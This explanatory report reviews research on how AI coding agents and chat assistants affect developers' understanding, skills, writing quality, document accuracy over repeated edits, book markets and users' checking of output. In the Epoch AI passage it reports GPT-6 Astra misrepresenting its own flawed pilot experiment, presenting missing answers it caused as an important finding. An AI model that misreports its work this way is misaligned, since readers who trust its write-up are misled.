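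The agent group did the first task faster and more accurately, but scored much lower on the questions, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Then everyone had 20 minutes to extend their game, for example by adding a reset button, with only the restricted chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, but the difference wasn't significant. Balepur and colleagues' analysis suggests that the agent had left its users with better code to build on but a weaker understanding of it, and that these effects roughly canceled out.

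The agent also made finished games a poor guide to how well students understood their code. Among students with the chatbot, those who had done better on an initial test of web programming built better games. Students with the agent did well on the first task whatever their background, but those who knew less still understood their code less.

Students who reviewed the agent's changes more carefully understood the code better, though not as well as students who wrote the code themselves. Seven students at some point approved the changes file by file, and they averaged 78% on the questions, still below the chatbot group's average. Six sometimes moved on to another request without reviewing the changes, and they averaged 62%. The careful reviewers had also done better on the initial test, so review may not explain the whole difference.

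The chatbot was so limited that users had to write or adapt much of their code by hand. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether developers understand less with an agent than with a chat assistant like the one Shen and Tamkin used, which would write all the code on request.

Oertel and colleagues compared code people wrote with a chat assistant to code they wrote themselves and code they had never seen. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program by hand and another with an assistant, and read only the description of a third. Once both written programs had passed the researchers' tests, the researchers planted errors in all three, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and asked the participants to find them.

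| | Wrote it by hand | Wrote it with AI | Had never seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to write | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Time spent looking for errors | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

Study participants understood code they had produced with AI better than a stranger's code, but less well than code they had written themselves. Memory explained part of the difference between their own code and the AI-assisted code. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in their own code, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code.

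AI saved participants about ten minutes of writing code and added only half a minute to the search for errors. But they missed 20% of the errors in the AI-assisted code, compared with 11.5% in code they wrote themselves. That difference could matter much more in payroll software than in a program that sorts holiday photos.

Each task in this study was a single short method, which people searched for errors soon after writing it. They were better at finding errors in code they had written themselves, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043) on a measure that combined the number of errors found with the time taken. The assistant ran on a fairly small open-weight model. A stronger model might need less correction and so leave people less involved, or it might write code that is easier to follow.

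Smaller studies give less clear results. Oertel and colleagues summarize two of them. In an experiment by Qiao and colleagues with 15 people, Copilot helped participants perform better when working on an existing program but did not improve their understanding of it. Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in understanding among 21 people, though those who let AI direct their work struggled without it. Samples of this size can easily miss a moderate effect. None of these experiments repeats the Trio trial exactly, but together they make it more likely that people have a weaker immediate understanding of code when AI writes it.

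People often notice when they understand AI-assisted code less well. In Oertel and colleagues' study, 12 of 33 participants rated their understanding of their own code higher than that of the AI-assisted code, three did the reverse, and 18 rated both the same. Ten said they had checked the AI's code only superficially, and one called it "a problem for my future self". The students who used the agent also knew that they understood less, but still preferred it to the chatbot. Developers may therefore knowingly give up some understanding for speed, which can be sensible, provided they can tell which code they will later need to understand.

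### Whether developers lose their skills

The Trio trial measured how well people learned a skill, so it can't show whether people lose skills they already have. Engineers at Anthropic and elsewhere worry about this loss, but the experiments that come closest to testing it involve work other than programming.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments on fractions and reading comprehension, with 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants could ask GPT-5 for help with a series of problems. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

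| Unaided results | Solved, after using AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 305 people | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions again, 585 people | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading, 168 people | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the early problems, but weaker participants with AI could pass that check by asking it for the answers. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone without AI beforehand and found a smaller gap of six percentage points. The difference in skipped problems was not significant.

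These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, probably too short for adults to forget how fractions work. More likely, people with AI missed the practice the others got, or found unaided work more tiresome after receiving instant answers. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they don't know how long the effect lasts. Developers also can't normally skip a difficult bug and still get paid.

Medicine provides a possible example of lasting skill loss. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses a study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI, their detection rate for precancerous growths when working without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But the patients seen before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection, and some related measures didn't fall significantly, so the study can't establish that the doctors lost skill.

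Long-term studies of developers record behavior or opinions rather than skill. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed two years of code editor activity from 400 developers who used AI and 400 who didn't. The AI users wrote much more code and deleted significantly more. The deletions could mean that they corrected the AI carefully, or that they accepted a lot of code they didn't need. In another long-term study, *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), professional engineers reported a modest shift towards checking work. That shift might preserve some debugging skill even as people get less practice at writing code.

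To detect a loss of skill, researchers would have to test the same developers before and after months of heavy AI use, without AI in both tests, and compare them with similar developers who used it less. They would need separate tests for finding a bug, designing a program and remembering a language's exact commands. Forgetting commands matters least, because a developer can look them up in seconds.

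### Code that developers have never understood

Developers have long relied on code they don't understand. Most couldn't explain in detail how a compiler translates their code into instructions for a processor. They use libraries they have never read, and Storey notes that they also copied solutions from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow without understanding them. Even before AI, no one person understood all of a large system.

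The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who insists that every developer must understand every line. Storey asks only that a team share enough understanding to change the system safely. For example, if an agent writes the code that converts date formats in the payroll program, the team can treat that code much like a library, provided they know exactly what it should do and have tested it well.

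The comparison with libraries and compilers is weaker when nobody understands the code. A popular library usually has maintainers who know how it works, and its many users have already found many of its faults. A payroll module that an agent wrote yesterday has one user and may have nobody who can explain it. A compiler follows fixed rules, while an agent fills the gaps in a plain English request with its own assumptions. If a developer asks for "monthly pay for all staff", the agent has to decide whether that includes people on unpaid leave.

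Agents also write code that compilers and other earlier tools left to people, such as the rules for who counts as staff. These rules are specific to one company and change often, so the team can't rely on outsiders to understand them.

Storey accepts that cognitive debt existed before AI, but argues that with AI it can grow faster and is harder to notice. A team using an agent can add a week's worth of code in an afternoon without anyone gaining even the partial understanding that would have come from writing it by hand.

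A developer could ask an agent to explain the code when she needs to know. This can work well for questions about what the code does, but less well for questions about why, because the code may not contain the reason. An agent can report that payments go out a day early, but it can only guess about the rejected batch unless somebody recorded it. Storey therefore recommends writing down important decisions when people make them, including the options they turned down.

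### Using AI without giving up understanding

People can also learn from AI. A developer can ask it why a line is there, request a simpler example, or question it about a language she has never used. Six participants in Oertel and colleagues' study said they used AI to help them understand code. AI may also lead people to attempt work they would otherwise have avoided. A Python developer who uses an agent to build something in Rust may learn less about Rust than if she had written the code by hand, but more than if she had not attempted the project. The experiments don't measure this benefit because every participant does the same task.

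The reports of learning still need to be checked against tests. In the Trio trial, people without AI reported learning more and also scored higher. None of the experiments described here found that people with AI understood more on average than those who did the work themselves.

How people use AI may matter more than whether they use it. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, participants who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as participants who had no AI. The groups had started with similar scores, so this comparison is more convincing than the one in the Trio trial, but participants again chose their own approach.

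Better evidence comes from a trial that Liu and colleagues summarize, in which high school students practiced mathematics with GPT-4. Students who used it freely did worse when they later worked without it, while a version designed to act as a tutor partly prevented this harm. Some coding tools have similar modes, such as Claude Code's learning and explanatory modes. It is not yet known whether these modes help professional developers as much as the tutor version helped students.

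Developers have found ways to stay involved. Seven of Oertel and colleagues' participants asked for smaller pieces of code at a time, and six spent extra time working through the AI's code. Another seven avoided AI for hobby projects or when learning something new. In the same study, people who pasted less of the AI's code and wrote more of their instructions in their own words found the planted errors faster, but they also chose how to work, so these habits may not be the reason.

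Storey recommends that teams hold sessions in which developers explain code they didn't write, and review problems together when something goes wrong. A team can also have an agent rebuild a feature in a different way, and learn about the design by comparing the two versions. Storey warns against letting AI write all the explanations, because a team can then have complete documentation that nobody has absorbed.

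These suggestions are sensible but largely untested at work. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) notes that no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom. A team could try the kind of question Balepur and colleagues asked their students. For example, before approving a change to the code that sends payroll to the bank, a developer could predict what will happen if the bank rejects one of 200 payments, then run the program to check.

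## Writing with chat assistants: time saved, quality, and errors over many turns

Chat assistants speed up short, self-contained writing tasks, and readers usually rate the results as better written. Correctness is harder to judge because no automatic test can check a report. Graders checked the substance in some studies, but in others they marked little more than the prose.

### The experiments of 2023

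Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks from their own line of work, such as a press release, a brief report or a delicate email. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT. That half took about 40% less time than the others, and experienced people from the same occupations graded their work 18% higher. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, point out that less skilled workers gained most.

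Participants in this experiment did not have to search a client's files or know a company's history, and the graders had no records to check the texts against. The experiment shows that ChatGPT helped people work faster and write prose that other professionals liked. It is weaker evidence that ChatGPT would help with a flood report, where most of the work is getting the figures right.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some of the consultants did 18 tasks related to launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, describing groups of customers and writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and received quality scores about 40% higher than those without it.

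The other consultants got a business case that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong. The spreadsheet seemed to support one recommendation, but details in the interview notes supported another. About 84% of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. Graders still rated the AI users' written advice higher, even when it was wrong, so AI users would have scored higher on both kinds of task if the researchers had graded only the writing.

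The "jagged frontier" in the title is the uneven boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks it does badly. People can't predict which side a task falls on from how hard it seems. Ethan Mollick, who worked on the study, thinks the boundary is still uneven, but he writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that it "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which makes the remaining weaknesses harder to describe.

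### Legal writing and office documents

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial in which law students completed six legal tasks using OpenAI's o1-preview, Vincent AI (a legal tool that retrieves sources before it answers), or no AI. Graders assessed the substance of the work as well as the prose. On five of the six tasks, quality per unit of time rose significantly with AI, by roughly 34% to 140% with o1-preview and 38% to 115% with Vincent.

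The researchers also looked for hallucinations, such as cases that don't exist. Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis, but their work included some invented material. Work done with Vincent, which retrieves its sources, contained about as little invented material as work done without AI. A tool of this kind can therefore save time without adding hallucinations, though the real cases it finds may still be the wrong ones to cite.

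Studies of ordinary office work usually measure time but not quality. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon et al., 2025) followed 7,137 people at 66 companies for six months. The researchers randomly assigned who received an AI tool built into their email, meeting and writing software. In the second half of the experiment, those who used the tool spent two fewer hours a week on email. The researchers found no change in how much work people did or what kinds of task they took on. Nobody graded the emails or documents, so the study can't show whether they became clearer, emptier or less accurate.

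### How AI does on whole assignments

More recent tests give models complete assignments without human correction along the way. They show the quality of the work a professional would be responsible for if she accepted the first draft, but they don't measure how much a chat assistant helps her.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work since February 2026, when the researcher Anson Ho had Claude Opus 4.5 analyze some data and write an article about the results. The article looked fine at first glance, but it had so many stylistic and factual problems that Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch. Ho gave AI a 5% chance of doing this task well enough by the end of 2026.

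*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that by October, Epoch AI had 11 tasks for testing AI models, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Its staff wrote a rubric of requirements that a human employee would also have to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task to a model.

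*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for six newer models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, a difference of 17 points, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

Many of the failures came from poor judgment. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and capped their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models, which could have convinced anyone who read only its write-up. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to follow but produced a chart too crowded to communicate much, while a staff designer given the same task drew a simple one.

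In November, models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, so asking a model to judge its own report may not help much. They did better on more clearly defined tasks, and two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would.

No model met the standard on any task, but this sounds worse than it is because tasks are removed as models master them, so those that remain will always be mostly failures. Before the October round, Epoch AI removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. The 82% figure doesn't mean that AI does 82% of the job, because easy requirements count as much as hard ones and someone still has to find the ones the model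 missed.

Tests on other organizations' work show a similar pattern. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, built 91 office tasks in which a model must sort through thousands of messy files and satisfy people who want different things. The files include chat threads, emails, meeting transcripts and data exports, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. In June, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks.

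Such a strict standard gives even fairly good work a very low score. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has an 85% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 only about 4% of the time (0.85^20). The other 97% of the work may therefore still have been useful. But no model scored above 50% on 31 of the 91 tasks, so some failures involved more than a single missing detail.

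Clients of freelancers care more about whether the whole product is good enough. For the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare AI's complete work on real freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered. Many of the projects involve design or media rather than writing. When the index began, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published by the Center for AI Safety in July 2026, reports that Fable 5 did so on 15.8%, about twice as many as Claude Opus 4.8.

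A document can also be bad advice because of what it omits, even if every sentence in it is true. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of professional tax work, describes a homeowner who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly replied that either date would qualify her for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she must have lived there for two of the five years before the sale, so she will lose the tax break if the sale slips past about August 2027. Surge AI sells data for training and testing AI, so it has reason to highlight such gaps. But the example shows why checking each statement in a document isn't enough, since the reader also has to know what should be there.

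### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In these tests, the model gets its assignment at the start. In a chat, people often work out what they want as they go, and the model starts writing before it has all the information.

Suppose the junior engineer asks a chat assistant to summarize the flood risk at the building site. She hasn't said who will read the summary or which records to trust, so the model writes it for a prospective buyer and uses every flood since 1950. She explains in her second message that the reader is an insurer, and in her third that the records from before 1990 are unreliable. The model changes the tone and deletes the old floods from the table, but it keeps the phrase "about once in fifty years", which was based on the full set of records. Each reply revises the one before, so a bad guess in the first reply can remain in the final summary.

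Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on six kinds of task. They split complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time. The models performed 39% worse on average than when they received the full instructions at once. When they received the same pieces in a single message, they did almost as well as with the original instructions, so most of the loss came from spreading the information over several messages.

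Over repeated runs of the same conversation, the models' best results were only slightly worse, but the models became much less reliable, with a wider gap between good and bad runs. A user normally sees only one run and can't tell whether it was a good one. Similarly, the robot engineers at AKE Technologies found that their agent's first answers were often better than its later ones in the same conversation.

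Researchers disagree about the cause. Laban and Hayashi describe models that make a mistake and don't recover. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reply that the models are capable enough but misread what the user means. They report that a method designed to correct these misunderstandings prevents much of the loss.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) provide some support for that view in *Found in Conversation*. They trained small models by having each one teach itself. The teacher saw the whole request in one message, while the student saw it in pieces and learned to respond as the teacher did. After training, the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. Since no stronger model helped them, they must already have had most of the ability they needed. Chen and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that even the strongest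 models still did worse over several messages.

Simulated users differ from real ones, who may notice a bad guess and object to it. Real users also forget what they said earlier, or let an error pass because the text reads well. As a precaution, once the engineer knows what she wants, she can start a new session, put all her requirements into one message and compare the result with the old draft.

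### Damage from repeated edits

Quality can also fall when every instruction is clear. A model that rewrites a whole document to change one part has to reproduce everything else correctly. The engineer might ask it to sort a table of floods by river instead of by date, and get back a table in the right order but with one water level changed from 1.8 to 1.3 meters. She could miss the error because she checks only the order, which is all she asked it to change.

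Small losses add up over many edits. If each edit independently damages 1% of a document, the share still intact after n edits is 0.99^n, or about 82% after 20 edits.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much models damage documents when editing them. They collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, fiction, music and computer code. So that no person had to read every version, they used pairs of edits that should cancel out. In one pair, a model splits a nonprofit's accounts into separate files by type of expense and then merges them back in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the final file matches the original.

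The researchers chained ten such pairs to make 20 edits. After each pair, a program compared the document's contents with the original. For a recipe, the program ignored harmless changes, such as writing 200 grams of butter as 0.2 kilograms, but penalized a change to 800 grams. The table shows the average match score for six of the 19 models. The last column gives the share of runs with at least one large failure, defined as a drop of ten points or more in a single pair of edits.

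| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |

The three best models lost about 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20, so a short trial would have been a poor predictor of performance over many edits.

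The best model's 80.9% is close to the 82% in the calculation, but the damage didn't build up at the steady rate used there. Large failures accounted for about 80% of the damage, and many edits did almost no harm. If each edit had a 2% chance of ruining half the document and otherwise changed nothing, the average loss per edit would still be 1%, and documents would still keep an average of 82% of their content after 20 edits. But about two-thirds of them (0.98^20) would be unchanged, and the rest would have lost at least half their content.

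Checking only a sample of documents can miss large failures. An engineer might look over five edited reports, find nothing wrong, and conclude that the model is safe to use, even though the sixth could contain a ruined table. Better models in the test had fewer of these large failures but were no better at avoiding small errors.

The kind of damage also changed as models improved. Weaker models mostly deleted material, which a reader may notice because the document is shorter or missing a section. The strongest models mostly kept the material but introduced errors into it, so the document still looked complete.

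Longer documents degraded more. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 had preserved 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) but only 59.9% of those ten times as long. Its final score on the main test also rose from 71.5% to 77.8% when the researchers removed related documents that the model didn't need.

The four GPT models that the researchers tested with tools for editing files and running code lost another six points on average. Such tools let a model write a program that moves a row without retyping it, but the models often rewrote the files anyway. The stronger models used code more often, and GPT-5.4 lost only three points. The researchers had built only a basic agent, and commercial agents that change a few lines at a time may do considerably better.

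Python coding was the only one of the 52 fields where most models could make 20 edits with almost no damage. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard in only 11 fields. Someone who has learned to trust an agent with code could therefore trust it too much with a financial statement.

The test was harsh in some ways. Every edit reorganized the document, whereas writers more often ask for a shorter paragraph or a different heading. Nobody read the document between edits, though many people skip that step too. Each edit took place in a new session, so long conversations didn't cause the damage, and starting a new chat won't prevent it. Writers can protect themselves by keeping the original, asking for changes to one passage at a time, and comparing versions with software that highlights every difference.

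The newest model in the test dates from March 2026, and later ones are probably better. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o finished with 14.7%, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, finished with 71.5%. At that rate of improvement, these percentages will soon be out of date. An editor who used any of these models on an important document would still need to compare the final version with the original.

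### Texts that resemble one another

Some effects of AI on writing appear only when many texts are compared. Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them use ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the stories with AI ideas better written and more creative, and the least creative writers improved most. But the stories with AI ideas were also more alike than those written alone. In Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment, consultants who used GPT-4 also produced better but less varied ideas.

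Stories written with a model's help resemble each other because many writers ask the same model for ideas. A writer who accepts its suggestion for a twist has a better story than before, but thousands of others may receive much the same suggestion, and none of them can see the similarity from their own draft.

How similar AI-assisted texts become depends on the model. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Padmakumar and He compared essays that people wrote with two versions of GPT-3. The essays became more alike with the version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, but not with the original. Today's chat assistants have all had this kind of training, but whether they have the same effect needs testing. Reimers and Waldfogel summarize the research as showing gains in fluency and coherence but mixed effects on novelty and diversity.

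For many documents, sameness does no harm. An insurer who reads flood reports from 20 engineering firms may prefer them all to have the same structure. Sameness is more of a problem when the reader wants independent opinions. If all 20 firms ask the same model which risks to consider, and its answer omits groundwater, their agreement will look like strong evidence that groundwater doesn't matter.

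### More books and lower average quality

Many more books have come out as writing has become easier. Reimers and Waldfogel counted new English-language e-books on Amazon in 30 categories and found that monthly releases rose from about 100,000 between 2020 and mid-2022 to more than 300,000 by late 2025. Travel books grew most, to about nine times their earlier peak, followed by sports at nearly seven times and self-help at more than five.

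Amazon told the *New York Times* that its own figures didn't show such a large increase, but it declined to share them (FlowingData, 2026). Official counts don't show a surge either. The number of new books with an ISBN, the publishing industry's standard identifier, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024. But people who self-publish e-books often don't obtain an ISBN or register the copyright, so these counts could easily miss the growth.

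The researchers ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and counted a book as an AI book if Pangram found any AI text in the preview. The share of AI books was close to zero before 2023 and passed 60% during 2025. That fits the release figures, because if people still write 100,000 of 300,000 books without AI, about two-thirds should be AI books. The method can't detect books whose authors used AI only for ideas or research.

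Reimers and Waldfogel define quality as whatever makes people buy a book, and estimate it mainly from the number of ratings. They adjust for older books having had more time to collect ratings. AI books attracted about 61% fewer ratings than other books in the same category and month. Their average star rating was also lower, at 4.22 compared with 4.46. Average quality fell because AI books made up a growing share of the total, while the quality of books without AI text stayed about the same.

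Readers can be better off even when the average book gets worse. Suppose a category used to gain 100 new books a month, of which 20 found a reasonable audience. It now gains 200 AI books as well, and 10 of those find a reasonable audience. The share of worthwhile books has dropped from 20% to 10%, but readers have 30 to choose from instead of 20. Reimers and Waldfogel found a similar pattern on Amazon, where the number of moderately popular books rose but the 200 most popular new books in each category and month were no better than before.

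They then estimated how much readers gained. In the simplest version of their model, the benefit to readers is proportional to

ln(1 + sum of e^q over all books)

where q is how appealing each book is. Because of the exponential, a book that is two units less appealing than another adds only about one-seventh as much to the sum. Thousands of weak books can therefore add very little. The table shows the results from a more detailed version, which also allows for how similar books are as substitutes.

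| Year | Share of new books with AI text | Added benefit to readers from AI books |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Rose to 30% | 0.4% |
| 2024 | Rose to 45% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | Passed 60% | 7.2% |

Book releases tripled, but the benefit to readers rose by only about 7%. This estimate depends on how readily readers substitute one book for another. With other plausible assumptions, the gain for 2025 ranges from 3% to 10%. The model also leaves out the time people spend searching through books they don't want, and including it would reduce the gain.

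Sales and ratings are especially poor measures of accuracy. A travel guide can sell well even if it recommends a hotel that closed years ago. The study didn't check the facts in any book, and the fastest growth was in nonfiction, where such errors matter most.

Most of the gap between AI books and others reflects which authors use AI. Authors who first published after 2022 used it in more than 40% of their books, compared with about 10% for established authors, and the established authors who used it tended to be less successful. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the gap was only 35% to 40% as large. In 2023, an author's AI books attracted about 35% fewer ratings than the same author's other books. This gap narrowed over the next two years, which the researchers attribute mainly to better models because they found no clear sign that authors improved with practice.

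Established authors as a group published more from 2024 onwards than their earlier pattern predicted, but they may be earning less for it. According to the abstract of a preprint listed on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on unpublished papers, the number of books with sales in a quarter grew 19.2-fold over the study period, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. Revenue per selling book fell in most genres, and books without AI text lost the most ground in the genres where AI had spread furthest. Among the best-selling books, those with a lot of AI text shared more distinctive language with existing books, and the overlap was greater for books that earned more.

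## Whether writers and analysts check and remember what AI wrote for them

A person who signs an AI-written report has less help finding mistakes than a developer who approves an AI-written program. A payroll export stops with an error message if it refers to a file that doesn't exist, but no error appears when a flood report cites a study that doesn't exist. Chat assistants also tend to write false sentences in the same assured tone as true ones, so the wording gives few hints about which sentences to check.

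The senior engineer who signs the flood report has to check its facts, for instance by comparing its figures with the rainfall records. She also has to judge its argument, because every figure can be right while the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, a site that hasn't flooded in ten years may still flood. Finally, she has to remember what she signed, so that she can explain it if the client asks a month later why the report recommends raising the ground floor. Someone can do one of these three tasks well and neglect the others, and most studies measure only one.

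### What knowledge workers report

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 real tasks and reported thinking critically during 59% of them. Critical thinking included setting a clear goal and improving the prompt, as well as checking the result.

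People who trusted AI with a task were less likely to report thinking critically about it. Participants rated their confidence in AI's ability to do each task from 1 to 5, and each additional point halved the odds that they reported thinking critically. For someone with a 60% chance of reporting it, one more point would lower that chance to about 43%. People who were more confident in themselves were more likely to report thinking critically. Each additional point raised the odds by about 30% when they rated their own ability to do the task, and by about 36% when they rated their ability to evaluate the AI's output.

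In their written answers, 125 people described testing the output against clear criteria, such as whether code ran or a text met a client's requirements. 114 people mentioned comparing the output with outside sources or their own knowledge. A nurse, for example, checked an AI-written pamphlet for diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines. Only 23 people described checking the sources the AI had cited.

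The most common reason for not thinking critically was trust in the AI (83 people). Others lacked the knowledge to inspect the answer (58), considered the task trivial (55) or had no time (44). One sales representative, who could lose the job for missing a daily quota, used AI to work faster and had little time to reflect on its answers. Eleven people thought checking wasn't their job. One of them wrote marketing copy with ChatGPT and left verification to teammates, which is reasonable as long as they know nobody has checked the text yet.

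The survey's main weakness is that participants reported on their own thinking. Lee and colleagues explained critical thinking with examples before asking about it, which made the question clearer but may have encouraged people to say yes. They acknowledge that some participants confused putting less effort into a task with thinking less critically about it. About 72% of participants were under 35, and all used AI regularly.

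The survey also can't show that confidence in AI makes people careless. People may trust AI most on tasks it does reliably, and it is sensible to spend less time checking a model's spelling if it rarely makes spelling mistakes. Researchers would have to know which outputs contained errors to separate justified trust from complacency. Microsoft Research has warned that people who finish sooner with AI risk weakening their cognitive "muscles", but a survey taken at one point in time can't detect this.

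### Fewer questions about finished documents

Chat records show what people typed but not what they thought. The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) used a Claude model to look for 11 kinds of behavior in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. In 12% of the conversations, Claude produced something such as a document, code or an interactive tool. The table compares these conversations with the rest.

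| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced a document, code or tool |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 points |
| Provided examples | +13.4 points |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 points |
| Checked facts | −3.7 points |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 points |

When people wanted a finished product, they gave more instructions but challenged the result less. Reviewers of agents' code similarly tended to instruct more and ask fewer questions. Anthropic suggests that work that looks finished may not seem to need more questions.

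It also offers less worrying explanations. Facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a screen layout. Users may also check the output outside the chat. If the engineer downloads the flood report and spends an hour comparing it with the rainfall records, the chat won't show it. The drops are only a few percentage points, so this kind of checking could easily account for them.

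Users who built on Claude's earlier answers were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as users who didn't, and four times as likely to point out missing context. Anthropic recommends building on earlier answers. But a longer conversation gives people more chances to do either, so the comparison can't show that continuing a conversation makes anyone more critical.

### Experiments with planted errors

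Researchers can measure checking more directly by giving people a wrong answer and counting who rejects it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this in three experiments with 1,372 people. They gave participants seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10 cents, which would bring the total to $1.20.

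In the first experiment, 238 of 359 people could consult a GPT-4o chat assistant beside each puzzle. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, each with a short explanation. These participants opened the chat on only about half of the puzzles. When they opened it and the answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

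That figure makes people look more gullible than they were. Without AI, participants got 54% of the puzzles wrong anyway, so many of those who followed the bad advice would probably have made the same mistake alone. The random assignment allows a fairer comparison:

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI available | 45.8% |
| AI available and right | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Assuming it had no effect when people left the chat closed, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where they opened it. People with access to AI were also more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

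Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish this from deliberately handing over part of a task, as someone does with a calculator. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. They counted it as surrender whenever someone followed a wrong answer, but that person could have thought hard about the AI's explanation and still found it convincing.

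The third experiment tested a remedy by giving some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and telling them after each puzzle whether they had been right.

| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the AI's wrong answer after opening the chat | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct when AI was unavailable | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

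With the reward and feedback, people rejected wrong AI answers twice as often, but they also solved more puzzles without AI. The gap between their accuracy without AI and their accuracy when the AI was wrong didn't shrink. It was 12 points without the reward and 19 points with it, though the figures for accuracy without AI come from one puzzle per person. The reward and feedback seem to have made people think harder in general, without removing the harm from bad advice. Such feedback is also rare in office work, where an engineer may never learn that a figure in her report was wrong.

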